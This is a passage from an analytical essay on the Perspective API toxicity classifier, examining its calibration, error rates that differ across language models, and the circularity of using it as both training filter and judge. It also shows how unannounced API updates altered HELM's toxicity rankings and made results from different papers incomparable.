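The API was of some use. Gehman and colleagues had three members of their team judge 100 documents from their web collection, and these judgements agreed with the API's 88% of the time. The correlation with its scores was 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. When they judged 100 texts written by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80% and the correlation to 0.65.

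With only 100 texts in each sample, a gap of eight percentage points could easily be chance. The drop in correlation is harder to dismiss, though it might partly reflect a narrower range of toxicity in GPT-2's texts. Either way, the 80% figure is more relevant to benchmarks, because the texts they score come from language models.

Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, ran a larger check on 950 sentences from chatbots' responses and the messages that prompted them. Three of the researchers labelled every sentence, and agreement with the API was 92.9%. That looks better than Gehman and colleagues' result, but the correlation was only 0.54. High agreement is easy to get when most texts are harmless. If 95% of them are, a program that never flags anything will agree with a perfect judge 95% of the time.

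Tests on ordinary social media posts give better evidence. *HateDay* (2024) compared hate speech detectors on a representative sample of one day's tweets. Jigsaw's Perspective API often beat academic models, though earlier tests on academic datasets had favoured those models. *HateDay* attributes the API's advantage to Jigsaw's effort to make it work on new, real-world text. All the detectors did much worse than the academic datasets had suggested, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* describes the API's absolute performance on real-world hate speech as very poor.

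*Bye Bye Perspective API* also says that its account may be lopsided, because Jigsaw published more about its tool than its commercial competitors did about theirs. The number of documented faults in a tool depends partly on how many people were able to examine it.

### Whether a score is a probability

Researchers also disagree about what a score such as 0.7 means. Gehman and colleagues wrote that it can be read as a probability of toxicity because Jigsaw had calibrated the model. If a classifier is calibrated, about 70% of the texts it scores at 0.7 are toxic. Jigsaw used isotonic regression, which adjusts the raw scores to match the observed shares of toxic texts without reversing the order of any two scores.

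*Bye Bye Perspective API* calls the scores uncalibrated. It notes that Jigsaw normalised them on a set of texts that was half toxic and half non-toxic, which no real collection resembles. Nogara and colleagues likewise wrote that the score is meaningless in absolute terms, although they also described it as an estimated probability that people will perceive a comment as toxic.

Both sides seem to be describing the same adjustment, and simple arithmetic reconciles most of what they say. Let *s* be the score and *π* the true share of toxic texts in the collection. Suppose that *s* is a correct probability for a half-toxic collection, and that toxic and harmless texts each get the same spread of scores elsewhere. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a text with score *s* is toxic as

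*sπ* / (*sπ* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *π*)).

| Score | If half the texts are toxic | If 10% are | If 2% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 21% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 50% | 16% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 84% | 50% |

So Gehman and colleagues' reading could be right for a collection like Jigsaw's, but it would be badly wrong for language models that seldom write anything toxic. If 2% of a model's texts are toxic, a text that just reaches HELM's threshold of 0.5 has about a 2% chance of being toxic. The toxic share of all flagged texts would be higher, since many toxic texts score well above 0.5. The second assumption will not hold exactly either, because language models do not write like newspaper commenters.

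A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss more toxic texts. *Digital Guardians* (2025), which tested the API on readers' comments from German newspapers, reports that the API's documentation recommends 0.7 to 0.9 for research. The HELM paper had cited the documentation in support of 0.5.

Scores can also put texts in the right order without being probabilities. Gehman and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.97 for the version they used, meaning a randomly chosen toxic text would outscore a randomly chosen harmless one 97% of the time. Changing the share of toxic texts would not affect the AUC, but it would change what fraction of the texts scoring 0.7 are toxic. A moderator who reads comments from the highest score down needs only the order, whereas HELM counts texts above a fixed threshold, so its results depend on where that threshold is set.

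### Three grades of knowing a flaw

People may mean any of three things when they say that a flaw is known, and each supports different conclusions.

- **Knowing that a flaw exists.** Examples are enough for this. The harmless sentences with swear words show that the API can mistake profanity for toxicity, and the Hindi insult shows that it can miss abuse. A suite's authors can warn readers about such errors but cannot say whether they change a model's score by a tenth of a percentage point or by ten points.
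- **Knowing its size.** This takes a sample that represents some population of texts, and a standard to compare the scores with. Nogara and colleagues had both for German tweets about vaccines, with English translations as the standard. Someone studying similar tweets could use their results to make a rough correction.
- **Knowing its size for the texts now being scored.** This takes a check on those texts themselves, or on a random sample of them, with the same version of the classifier. Jigsaw retrained the API without always telling users, so even a careful estimate could go out of date.

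Gehman and colleagues came close to the last of these for GPT-2 when they judged 100 of its texts, but 80% agreement doesn't show how many of the errors were false alarms, which raise a model's toxicity score, and how many were misses, which lower it. The error rate on GPT-2's texts also may not hold for a model that swears less or writes in a different style.

When HELM called the API's flaws "established", there was good evidence that they existed and, for some kinds of human writing, there were estimates of their size. But HELM had no human check on the toxicity labels for any of the 30 models it compared, so there was no way to know whether the API made the same errors at the same rate for each.

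## When a shared flaw cancels out of a comparison and when it does not

Someone can acknowledge every documented error in the Perspective API and still think HELM was right to use it, because HELM used it to compare models. The argument has four steps.

1. The purpose of the suite is to compare models.
2. The same classifier scores every model.
3. The classifier's errors therefore fall on all the models alike.
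4. Errors that fall on all the models alike do not disturb the comparison.

HELM does not spell out the argument that a shared flaw cancels out of a comparison, but anyone who trusts the order of the models in its toxicity results relies on something like it. The argument works for many instruments. For example, a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy still shows which of two people is heavier, and by how much.

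Using the same classifier does not guarantee the same errors. For example, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a fingertip, tend to read too high on people with dark skin. A nurse who uses one oximeter the same way on every patient may still rank two patients in the wrong order.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an automated judge that decides whether an AI system's response is acceptable. Two systems each respond unacceptably half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. Yet it reports that 46% of the first system's responses and 60% of the second's are unacceptable, because it misses more of the first system's bad responses and wrongly flags more of the second system's good ones. A reader would conclude that the second system is worse, although the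 two are equally bad.

### Measurement invariance

The argument depends on a condition that psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational testing, calls measurement invariance. It holds when a test relates to what it is meant to measure in the same way for every group that takes it. For a toxicity classifier used to compare language models, this means that its sensitivity (the chance that it flags a toxic text) and its specificity (the chance that it does not flag a harmless one) are the same whichever model wrote the text.

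*Position* (2025), a paper that objects to giving AI systems tests designed for people, calls invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. It also mentions weaker forms, including one in which scores respond equally strongly to the construct in every group but may start from different baselines. If only this form held for the API, readers could not compare two models' toxicity directly. They could still compare how much each model's toxicity rises when the prompts become toxic, because subtracting a model's earlier score from its later one removes its baseline.

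"Model B is more toxic than model A" is an interpretation of two scores, and it needs evidence just as much as "2% of model B's texts are toxic" does. The evidence is different, and sometimes easier to get, since a metric can misstate both models' toxicity and still rank them correctly. Standardisation doesn't supply that evidence, though people sometimes talk as if a metric that lacks validity can still be relied on for comparison.

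A good reliability score does not show that a comparison is valid. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Dorner and colleagues gave a standard personality questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree both with a statement and with its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people. A common reliability statistic could still look good, so anyone who checked only that statistic might have gone on to compare the models' personalities with those of people.

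### Two models with true rates of 1% and 2%

Let *t* be the share of a model's texts that are toxic, *Se* the classifier's sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The measured rate *m* is then

*m* = *Se* × *t* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *t*).

The first term covers the toxic texts the classifier catches, and the second covers the harmless texts it flags by mistake. Suppose that 1% of model A's texts and 2% of model B's are toxic, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% for both. Out of 10,000 texts from A, it flags 80 of the 100 toxic ones and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, for a total of 278, or 2.78%. Out of 10,000 from B, it flags 160 toxic texts and 196 harmless ones, for a total of 356, or 3.56%.

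The measured rates still rank A and B correctly. But the difference shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.78, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.28, so a reader would think B is only slightly more toxic than A when it is twice as toxic. The measured rates are also far too high, with A's nearly three times its true rate.

Rearranging the formula shows why:

*m* = (1 − *Sp*) + (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) × *t*.

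The classifier adds the same 2 points to both models, like the bathroom scale, and this part disappears when a reader subtracts one score from the other. But it also multiplies every true rate by 0.78, and subtraction does not remove that. Even perfectly shared error therefore preserves only the order of the models and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. (It preserves the order only if the multiplier is positive, meaning that the classifier flags toxic texts more often than harmless ones.)

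The multiplier also explains why overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a classifier. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) simulated 100,000 cases in which someone picks one of three automated judges and uses it to rank five models. Picking the judge with the best accuracy or F1 score led to roughly 30–50% more ranking error than picking the one with the best balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rises and falls with the multiplier.

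The smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. HELM used about 1,000 test items per scenario. With 1,000 independent texts from each model, the measured gap of 0.78 points is no larger than its standard error, so A could easily score as the more toxic model by chance. A perfect classifier would show a gap of 1 point with a standard error of about 0.54. Ranking the models with the same confidence using the flawed classifier would take about 3.4 times as many texts.

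All of this assumes that the error is shared. The next table varies only the classifier's specificity for A.

| Specificity for A | Measured rate, A | Measured rate, B | B minus A | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.79% | 3.56% | 1.77 points | Right order, difference exaggerated |
| 98% | 2.78% | 3.56% | 0.78 points | Right order, difference understated |
| 97% | 3.77% | 3.56% | −0.21 points | Wrong order |
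| 96% | 4.76% | 3.56% | −1.20 points | Wrong order, by a wide margin |

The order of the two models flips once specificity for A drops below about 97.2%, which takes only eight more false alarms per thousand harmless texts. At 96%, the scores no longer support any claim about the models' levels, difference or order. The top row shows that unequal errors can also make a real difference look bigger than it is.

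Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity at 98% for both models, the classifier's sensitivity for B would have to fall from 80% to below 41% before B appeared less toxic than A. Toxic texts are rare in this example, so a change in sensitivity applies to few texts, while a change in specificity applies to nearly all of them. When models seldom write anything toxic, false alarms over swear words and names of social groups are therefore more likely to distort their ranking than missed threats and coded insults are.

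If anything, the error rates in this example are too low for the API. When Si and colleagues checked it against their own labels of chatbot conversations, it caught 64% of the toxic sentences, and 53% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. If the 92.9% agreement they reported covers the same sentences, its specificity was about 95%. With those values, true toxicity rates of 1% and 2% would appear as roughly 5.6% and 6.2%.

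### How one classifier comes to have several error rates

A classifier's specificity can depend on who wrote the texts, even though the classifier applies the same rule to all of them. Specificity is an average over harmless texts, and some harmless texts are harder to classify than others.

Suppose that a classifier correctly leaves 99% of ordinary harmless texts unflagged, but only 60% of harmless texts that contain swear words. If 2.5% of a model's harmless texts contain swear words, the classifier's specificity for that model is 98%. If 7.7% do, it is 96%. These two specificities reversed the order of A and B. A difference in how often the models' harmless texts contain swear words is enough to produce them, even if the classifier treats no text differently because of its source.

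The same would happen with any feature that the classifier overreacts to, such as a dialect, the German language or the word "gay". For each documented weakness of the API, the false alarms are shared if all the models use the feature equally often in harmless text, and the error is differential if they don't.

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) showed how much damage this can do even when the API performs well. On 448,000 human-labeled news site comments released by Jigsaw, the API's accuracy was 92% and its F1 score was 0.79, far better than in most other tests. But it wrongly flagged comments as toxic more often when the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity, although the correlation between disclosure and error was only 0.12.

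They then asked whether toxic comments get fewer likes, allowing for whether the writer disclosed an identity. They found a small negative relationship between likes and toxicity with the API's labels but none with the human labels, so the API's labels had produced a false result.

In a simple analysis, classification errors that are unrelated to the things being compared can only blur a real difference, as in the 98% row of the table, so any difference still found must be genuine. When the errors are related to the things being compared, they can bias the result in any direction. TeBlunthuis and colleagues say it is a widespread misconception that errors can only blur a difference.

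However, these comments were written by people and came from the kind of website the API was built for. To find out whether the API makes the same errors across language models, someone has to compare its scores for several models with human judgements.

### Human ratings of detoxified models

A year before HELM came out, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tried several ways of making a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic. Their paper, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), compared the Perspective API's toxicity scores for the results with human ratings.

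They used three methods, alone and in combination:

- **Filtering the training data.** They scored the web documents in the training set with the API, removed those above a threshold, and trained a new model on the rest. At the strictest threshold, 0.05, only 22% of the documents remained.
- **Filtering the output.** The model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt, and a separate classifier chose one it considered harmless, or the least toxic if none passed.
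- **Steering.** A method called PPLM nudged the model's internal state away from toxic text as it wrote.

On RealToxicityPrompts, the API scored at least one of the original model's 25 continuations as toxic for 44% of the non-toxic prompts and 87% of the toxic ones. Combining all three methods reduced these figures to 1% and 8%.

The researchers then had people rate 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three raters per continuation. Because high scores had become rare, they included extra high-scoring texts and later weighted the results to compensate. The raters used labels adapted from the API's own rating instructions. They also saw the prompt, which HELM's procedure does not send to the API, and judged whether the continuation added to the prompt's toxicity. The raters agreed moderately with one another (0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is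 chance).

On average, people also rated the detoxified versions as less toxic, and versions with lower API scores mostly had lower human toxicity ratings. This is good evidence for the shared-error argument, at least for large differences between versions of one model.

Welbl and colleagues found that the more strongly they detoxified a model, the fewer of its continuations with API scores above 0.75 people considered toxic. After the strongest measures, most of these high scores were false alarms. The correlation between human ratings and API scores also fell, from 0.49 for the original model to 0.30 for the model with the most heavily filtered training data, and to 0.17 when they filtered that model's output as well.

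Rarer toxicity alone would have this effect, so it doesn't prove that the API's error rates changed from one model to the next. If the API had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% for every model, false alarms would make up about a third of the flagged texts for a model that is toxic 5% of the time, and over four-fifths for a model that is toxic 0.5% of the time. The falling correlation may have a similar cause, because it is harder to find a relationship when nearly all the texts are harmless. The correlation also didn't fall everywhere. It was 0.59 with steering alone and back at 0.49 with all three methods combined, although the combined version had only three texts in the highest band of scores.

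Their results for dialect are harder to explain this way. The researchers prompted the models with tweets in African-American English and in the English more typical of white Americans. With the original model, the API flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 72% of the African-American English prompts and 59% of the others. After strict filtering, the figures were 22% and 14%. People who rated 100 continuations for each model and dialect found little difference between the dialects, with average ratings of 0.11 and 0.10 for the original model and 0.02 and 0.04 for the filtered one. Samples this small could hide a modest real difference, but the API's scores suggested a large one. If two models differed in how often they wrote in African-American English, the API would probably rate the one that used it more as more toxic for that reason alone.

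The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's flagged texts (those scoring above 0.5) and in 30.2% of those from the most heavily filtered of the detoxified models. One of the researchers read 50 texts from this group and found that about a third were clearly toxic, a third were false alarms and a third were unclear.

As models become less toxic, their measured toxicity rates approach the level that false alarms alone would produce. At that level, models' scores may differ mostly because their harmless texts set off the classifier at different rates. Welbl and colleagues doubted that pushing the scores lower would make the text any less toxic to people.

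### One classifier as both filter and judge

Welbl and colleagues filtered their models' output with a separate classifier so that the API would not both filter and grade the same texts. The classifier was not fully independent, since they trained it on the labelled comments that Jigsaw had released. They did use the API to filter the models' training data, and explained in a footnote that it was the closest match to the target of the automatic evaluation.

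Other developers also used the Perspective API to filter training data. *Bye Bye Perspective API* lists 29 papers that did so. It notes that Google and DeepMind reported the practice and that Cohere, another AI developer, described a related one. Evaluating the resulting model with the same API is circular.

Circularity makes the errors unequal in a predictable way. The filter removes texts that the API flags, rightly or wrongly, so the model sees fewer swear words and fewer harmless texts about gay people. It will then write fewer harmless texts that the API wrongly flags, which raises the API's specificity for that model. The filter keeps toxic texts that the API misses, such as polite threats and coded insults. If the model learns to be toxic mainly in those ways, the API's sensitivity for it goes down. Both changes lower the model's measured toxicity.

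Suppose two models, one filtered and one unfiltered, are each toxic 2% of the time. On the unfiltered model, the classifier has its usual sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 98%, so the measured rate is 3.56%. If filtering changes these to 60% and 99%, the filtered model's measured rate is 2.18%. The filtered model looks almost 40% less toxic, even though both models have the same true rate.

People also found the filtered models in the DeepMind study less toxic, so the better scores did not come only from the API's own mistakes. Nobody has measured how much of the improvement was real and how much came from the circularity. Filtering also made the models worse at predicting text in general, especially text by or about marginalised groups, and the toxicity score could not measure this loss.

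This is a case of Goodhart's law. In Marilyn Strathern's version, which *Bye Bye Perspective API* applies to toxicity scores, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. People usually cite the law to explain why scores rise without quality improving, but it is just as much a problem for comparisons, because some developers optimize for the measure more than others. If every developer filtered with the API to the same degree, the models' scores might all be wrong in much the same way and the ranking still correct. But when one developer filters heavily and another doesn't, the first developer's model scores better for avoiding whatever the classifier reacts to.

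A suite's success can also undermine its comparisons. The more attention a ranking gets, the more reason developers have to work on the score, and those who do will gain an advantage over those who don't.

Replacing the API with a language model as judge creates a newer form of the same problem, because developers now often train models on text that other models wrote. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its own output. The average bias score was 23.6% when the judge had written the training data, 8.9% when a different model from the judge's series had written it, and 2.8% when the data came from an unrelated series. A suite that uses a popular model as its judge may therefore favour every developer who trained on that model's output.

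### Tests of invariance across language models

Since 2025, researchers have directly tested whether a measure works equally well for different language models. The tests below give some idea of how often this assumption fails, though none of them involves the Perspective API.

The clearest case of a shared flaw failing to cancel out comes from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). Two language models judged whether two others, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had answered exam-style questions correctly. Because the correct answers were known, Fiedler could calculate the judges' error rates for each model separately. In biology, both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but one judge's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind and the other's put it 11.5 points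 behind.

The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, comes from the same family as the model it marked down, so favouritism can't explain the lower marks. The two judges also agreed closely, which would have reassured anyone who didn't have the correct answers. Averaging two judges' ratings, as HELM Safety does, would not have helped.

A close comparison can go wrong even when the judges' error rates look similar for both models. In mathematics, Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the judges handled the two models, which were almost equally accurate, yet both judges put Gemma about 4 points behind. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct measured rates with a sample of human labels, but applying one model's error rates to both models made the biology result worse.

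Psychometricians can look for problem questions without knowing the correct answers. They compare people of equal overall ability from different groups and check whether the groups have the same chance of passing each question. If they don't, the question shows differential item functioning. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) explains that one group's advantage may be the same at every level of ability, or it may grow or shrink as ability rises.

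Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied this method to HarmBench, one of the five tests in HELM Safety. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, matched by how often they refused harmful requests overall. On 13 of the 398 requests, the two developers' models still differed by more than chance would explain.

The cause may be HarmBench's mix of plain harmful requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A model's results on the last kind may depend more on what it has memorised than on what it is willing to do. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately within each kind, only one request still stood out. They warned that this finer matching could also hide real differences between the developers, and that the groups were small.

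The method can also miss a consistent bias because it estimates a model's ability from the same scores it is checking. If a judge were harsher on one developer's models across every request, those models would appear less able, and no single request would stand out. A clean result therefore doesn't rule out unequal error, which would not cancel out of a comparison and could reverse a ranking. Detecting it requires an outside standard, such as human ratings.

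Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested how rankings change when a benchmark keeps only the half of its questions on which equally able models from different families perform most alike. They studied five widely used benchmarks and five model families, including Llama and Qwen. The overall order changed little, but close comparisons often flipped. On four of the benchmarks, between 31% and 47% of pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other changed places, compared with 11% to 25% for random halves of the same length. On the fifth, the selected half reversed no more of these pairs than a random half. No family gained consistently across benchmarks, so the differences between families on individual questions did not amount to a general bias for or against any of them.

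Other results suggest that serious failures are not the norm. *RankLLM* (2026) looked for questions on which a single model family accounted for more than 90% of the failures, weighted by the strength of the failing models. It found 246 among 35,550, but milder imbalances would not meet that threshold. *KnowVis* (2026) had people correct an automated judge's errors on 50 pictures from five image generators. No generator moved more than one place, although one place is not trivial in a ranking of five.

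So a shared metric usually ranks two models correctly when the difference between them is large, but often ranks them wrongly when it is small. How large the difference must be for the ranking to be reliable depends on how much the false alarm rate varies between models. If two models are equally toxic but the classifier's false alarm rates for them differ by slightly more than *g* points, their measured toxicity will differ by *g* points.

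On the non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, no model in HELM had a measured toxicity rate above 3.4%. If the API's specificity were 99.5% on one model's text and 96.6% on another's, their measured rates would be 0.5% and 3.4% even if neither wrote anything toxic. HELM's results don't rule that out, and Si and colleagues' figures suggest that the API's specificity on chatbot conversations was lower than either. False alarms alone are a much less plausible explanation for YaLM's 15.7% on toxic prompts, because the API would have to flag nearly one in six harmless texts to produce that rate.

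## Whether the kept metric allowed comparison over time

People who defend a metric for the sake of comparability may mean any of three comparisons. A suite may compare models that it scores at the same time. Readers may want to compare this year's models with older ones to see whether language models are getting less toxic. Researchers often compare their own result with a number from someone else's paper.

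A suite can compare models scored at the same time only if its classifier makes similar errors on each model's text. Comparing different years also requires the classifier to stay the same, and comparing separate studies further requires the same procedure, including the number of continuations. Jigsaw retrained the Perspective API without always telling users and gave them no way to call an older version. That alone makes comparisons between years and between studies doubtful, and it probably also damaged the comparison between models in HELM.

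### The same sentences, scored twice

To measure the effect of these updates, Pozzobon and colleagues used the API in February 2023 to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored before September 2020. The sentences were the same, so any difference in scores had to come from the API.

The number of prompts labelled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper reports 49%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, while only 232 became toxic. The dataset's four toxicity bands had each held 25,000 sentences, but the lowest now held 48,600 and the highest 5,228.

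Some of these changes were plainly corrections. The score for the start of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 in the older version to 0.01 in the newer one. A question about developing an "IoT product" (a device connected to the internet) fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and a statement about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The ten largest falls that Pozzobon and colleagues list all involve harmless text.

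The largest rises are more mixed. The newer version recognised swear words that the older one had missed, often because the writer had fused them with other words. But one of these prompts used a swear word only to say how much dog mess someone had to shovel, and its score rose from 0.29 to 0.80. So the update seems to have made the API better at detecting swear words but more prone to treating profanity as toxicity. These are the most extreme cases, and nobody had people label the other 10,000 or so prompts, so the overall gain in accuracy is unknown.

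### HELM's ranking after five months

In April 2023, five months after HELM's release, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored continuations of all 37 models then in its RealToxicityPrompts scenario. On toxic prompts, the toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the furthest, from 35th place to 23rd (first is least toxic), because its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. An Anthropic model dropped five places because its toxic fraction rose from 0.093 to 0.095. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places even though its toxic fraction stayed at 0.101.

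Expected maximum toxicity was no steadier. It changed for 18 models and produced 21 changes of rank.

These rank changes are less serious than they sound because many models had similar scores. After rescoring, only 0.011 separated 23rd place from 34th. If HELM's 1,000 prompts include toxic ones in the same proportion as the full dataset, each model's figure comes from about 1,100 continuations and has a standard error of about 0.009. A different random draw of prompts could therefore have changed the middle rankings about as much as the API's update did.

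Most scores hardly changed, and the average change in the detailed results was about 0.002. The paper's text gives an average of 0.018, which can't be right because no model's score changed by more than 0.017. Results for the least toxic models barely changed, and Cohere's models stayed in the top ten. Pozzobon and colleagues worked at Cohere and its research lab, but Cohere's models had also led the ranking before the rescoring.

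In the detailed results, the pattern of changes matters more than their average size. The scores of six OpenAI models fell by between 0.003 and 0.017, while those of most models from other developers changed by 0.001 or not at all. This is most likely because HELM's team had scored those six earlier, with an older version of the API. The update may instead have happened to suit the way those six models write, but text-davinci-002 is also from OpenAI and its score did not change.

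If that explanation is right, HELM's published ranking mixed toxicity scores from different versions of the API. Readers thought the models had been tested under the same conditions, but differences in toxicity scores partly reflected when each model was scored. Any suite that keeps adding models will have this problem if it uses a tool that changes without notice. Pozzobon and colleagues recommended keeping a fixed set of control texts and rescoring it with every new model. If the control scores change, the suite should rescore everything.

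### Old prompt labels with new scores

The prompts need rescoring as well as the continuations. Researchers report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and most of them, including Liang and colleagues, took those labels from the original dataset. Scoring new continuations in 2023 but keeping the 2020 labels mixes two versions of the API in one result. Pozzobon and colleagues called this incorrect and compared it with rescoring both prompts and continuations. The table gives the toxic fraction on toxic prompts for four of HELM's models.

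| Model | As published | Continuations rescored, old prompt labels | Continuations and prompts rescored |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.128 |
| OpenAI text-ada-001 | 0.065 | 0.054 | 0.098 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.141 |
| Cohere command-medium-beta | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.028 |

All the figures in a row are based on the same stored sentences. For text-curie-001, rescoring the continuations made the model look less toxic than the published figure did, and rescoring the prompts as well made it look more toxic. Rescoring the continuations moved its rank from 35th to 23rd, and rescoring both would put it at about 27th.

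A toy example shows why. Suppose a suite has 1,000 prompts, and a model's continuations are toxic 2% of the time after 780 harmless prompts, 6% after 100 mildly rude ones and 12% after 120 vicious ones. If the old labels count both the rude and the vicious prompts as toxic, the model's toxic fraction on toxic prompts is 9.3%. The updated API labels the mildly rude prompts non-toxic. The figure for toxic prompts then rises to 12%, because only the vicious ones are left. The figure for non-toxic prompts also rises, from 2% to about 2.5%, because the mildly rude prompts lead to toxic continuations more often than the harmless ones do. The model's overall rate is still 3.6%.

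Keeping the old labels leaves prompts in the toxic group that the new version of the scorer rates as harmless, so the model looks less toxic than it would if one version had scored everything. Rescoring the prompts doesn't make the results comparable with earlier ones either, because the published 0.107 and the fully rescored 0.128 cover different sets of prompts.

### Numbers from other people's papers

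The same updates distort comparisons between studies, and researchers often can't rescore another team's texts because the team never released them. Pozzobon and colleagues were able to rescore continuations from UDDIA, a 2022 method for making a model less toxic and less biased as it writes. The UDDIA team had taken its baseline results from a 2021 paper. Rescoring a few months after UDDIA's publication lowered its expected maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop.

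That shift is large compared with the improvements reported in this research. When Gehman and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 less toxic, blocking a list of offensive words lowered its expected maximum toxicity on non-toxic prompts from 0.51 to 0.48, and shifting its vocabulary lowered it to 0.46. A method that had no effect could have appeared to beat both if its outputs were newly scored and the baseline's scores were old.

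When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods, UDDIA looked worse relative to the baselines than it had in the published results, and further training on non-toxic text looked better. The other baselines mostly kept their relative positions. UDDIA's published lead may therefore have come partly from a more lenient version of the API, although the results can't show how much of it did.

Even if the classifier had never changed, many published figures would not be comparable, because researchers use the same prompts in different ways. *RealToxicityPrompts* set out one procedure, but HELM and two papers on language models, Google's *GLaM* (2021) and Meta's *LLaMA* (2023), used different ones. All four used the Perspective API.

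| | Prompts | Continuations per prompt | How the model picks each token | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | About 100,000 | 25 | At random from the likeliest tokens that together have 90% probability | Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability |
| *GLaM* | 10,000 | 25 | At random from the 40 likeliest tokens | Toxicity of continuations at each level of prompt toxicity |
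| Liang and colleagues | 1,000 | 5 | At random, with settings that differ from the original | Toxic fraction |
| *LLaMA* | About 100,000 | 1 | Always the likeliest token | Average score |

HELM's results are based on five continuations per prompt, while the original metrics from Gehman and colleagues' test are based on 25. Stanford AIMS Lab's record of the test describes the two as "not directly comparable". Pozzobon and colleagues also noticed that HELM's default settings could make some models write nearly the same continuation five times. *GLaM* allowed up to 100 tokens per continuation, compared with 20 in the original procedure, so its model had more opportunity to write something offensive.

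Some teams change the classifier as well, so two results labelled "RealToxicityPrompts" may have only the prompts in common. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) describes a benchmark suite for the European Union's AI Act that uses RealToxicityPrompts with Detoxify, an open classifier. The suite reports one minus the average toxicity, so a higher score is better.

*LLaMA* reports that comparison with earlier models was "difficult" because its team had no control over the API's pipeline. It describes its scores as "comparable" (the quotation marks are in the paper) with those in the literature, such as 0.087 for DeepMind's Chinchilla, but notes that the studies differed in sampling, number of prompts and "time of API".

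LLaMA's four sizes scored between 0.104 and 0.128 on the basic prompts. Chinchilla's score was lower, but the comparison doesn't show which model was more toxic. *LLaMA* bases its main conclusion, that toxicity rises with size, mostly on its own models. They all went through the same procedure, and the largest scored highest. This was a sensible use of the API because it relied on a comparison within one study and treated Chinchilla's score as background.

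### A fixed classifier in place of the API

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, avoided the problem by dropping the API. They were testing a way to make models less toxic by turning down the neurons that respond most to toxic text, so they needed to compare each model before and after the change. They objected that the API has no "model pinning", which would let a user stay on one version. They could not be sure that the classifier would stay the same even during their own research, and they worried that Google might discontinue the API.

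To find a replacement, they ran the API and seven public classifiers on the same texts and measured each classifier's agreement with the API using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A classifier based on the language model RoBERTa agreed most, at 0.66. Its makers had trained it on data that Jigsaw released, which probably explains much of the agreement. Most of the others agreed far less, and the share of texts they flagged ranged from 6% to 88%.

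Replacing the API with a RoBERTa classifier let Suau and colleagues compare their own results with each other, and anyone who downloads the same classifier can repeat the scoring years later. But their results can't be compared directly with those in earlier papers. The RoBERTa classifier flagged 41.2% of the texts and the API flagged 55.7%, so a model would look less toxic just because the classifier had changed.

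They also picked the classifier for its agreement with the API, because they had no correct labels to test it against. A candidate that corrected the API's mistakes would therefore have scored lower than one that repeated them. The classifier gave them a measure that does not change over time, but they had no evidence that it was more valid than the API.

Checking whether classifiers agree is still useful, because they may be designed to detect different things. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* includes a model's sales pitch for marijuana seeds that scored 0.93 on Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard and 0.08 on the Perspective API. Both scores may be correct, because Llama Guard is meant to detect unsafe content, and the text may be unsafe without being rude to anyone.

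### Updating and freezing

Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain. People invent slurs and coded insults and disguise words to get past moderators. Lees and colleagues noted that online communities develop their own language over time. On mixed-language comments from Jigsaw's own traffic, their multilingual model raised the AUC (the chance that a toxic text scores higher than a harmless one) from 0.72 to 0.90, although the older API did not officially support all those languages. The new model also handled letters swapped for symbols better. Jigsaw had promised in a 2021 press release to "continuously train and retrain" its models, so users knew in general that the scores would change.

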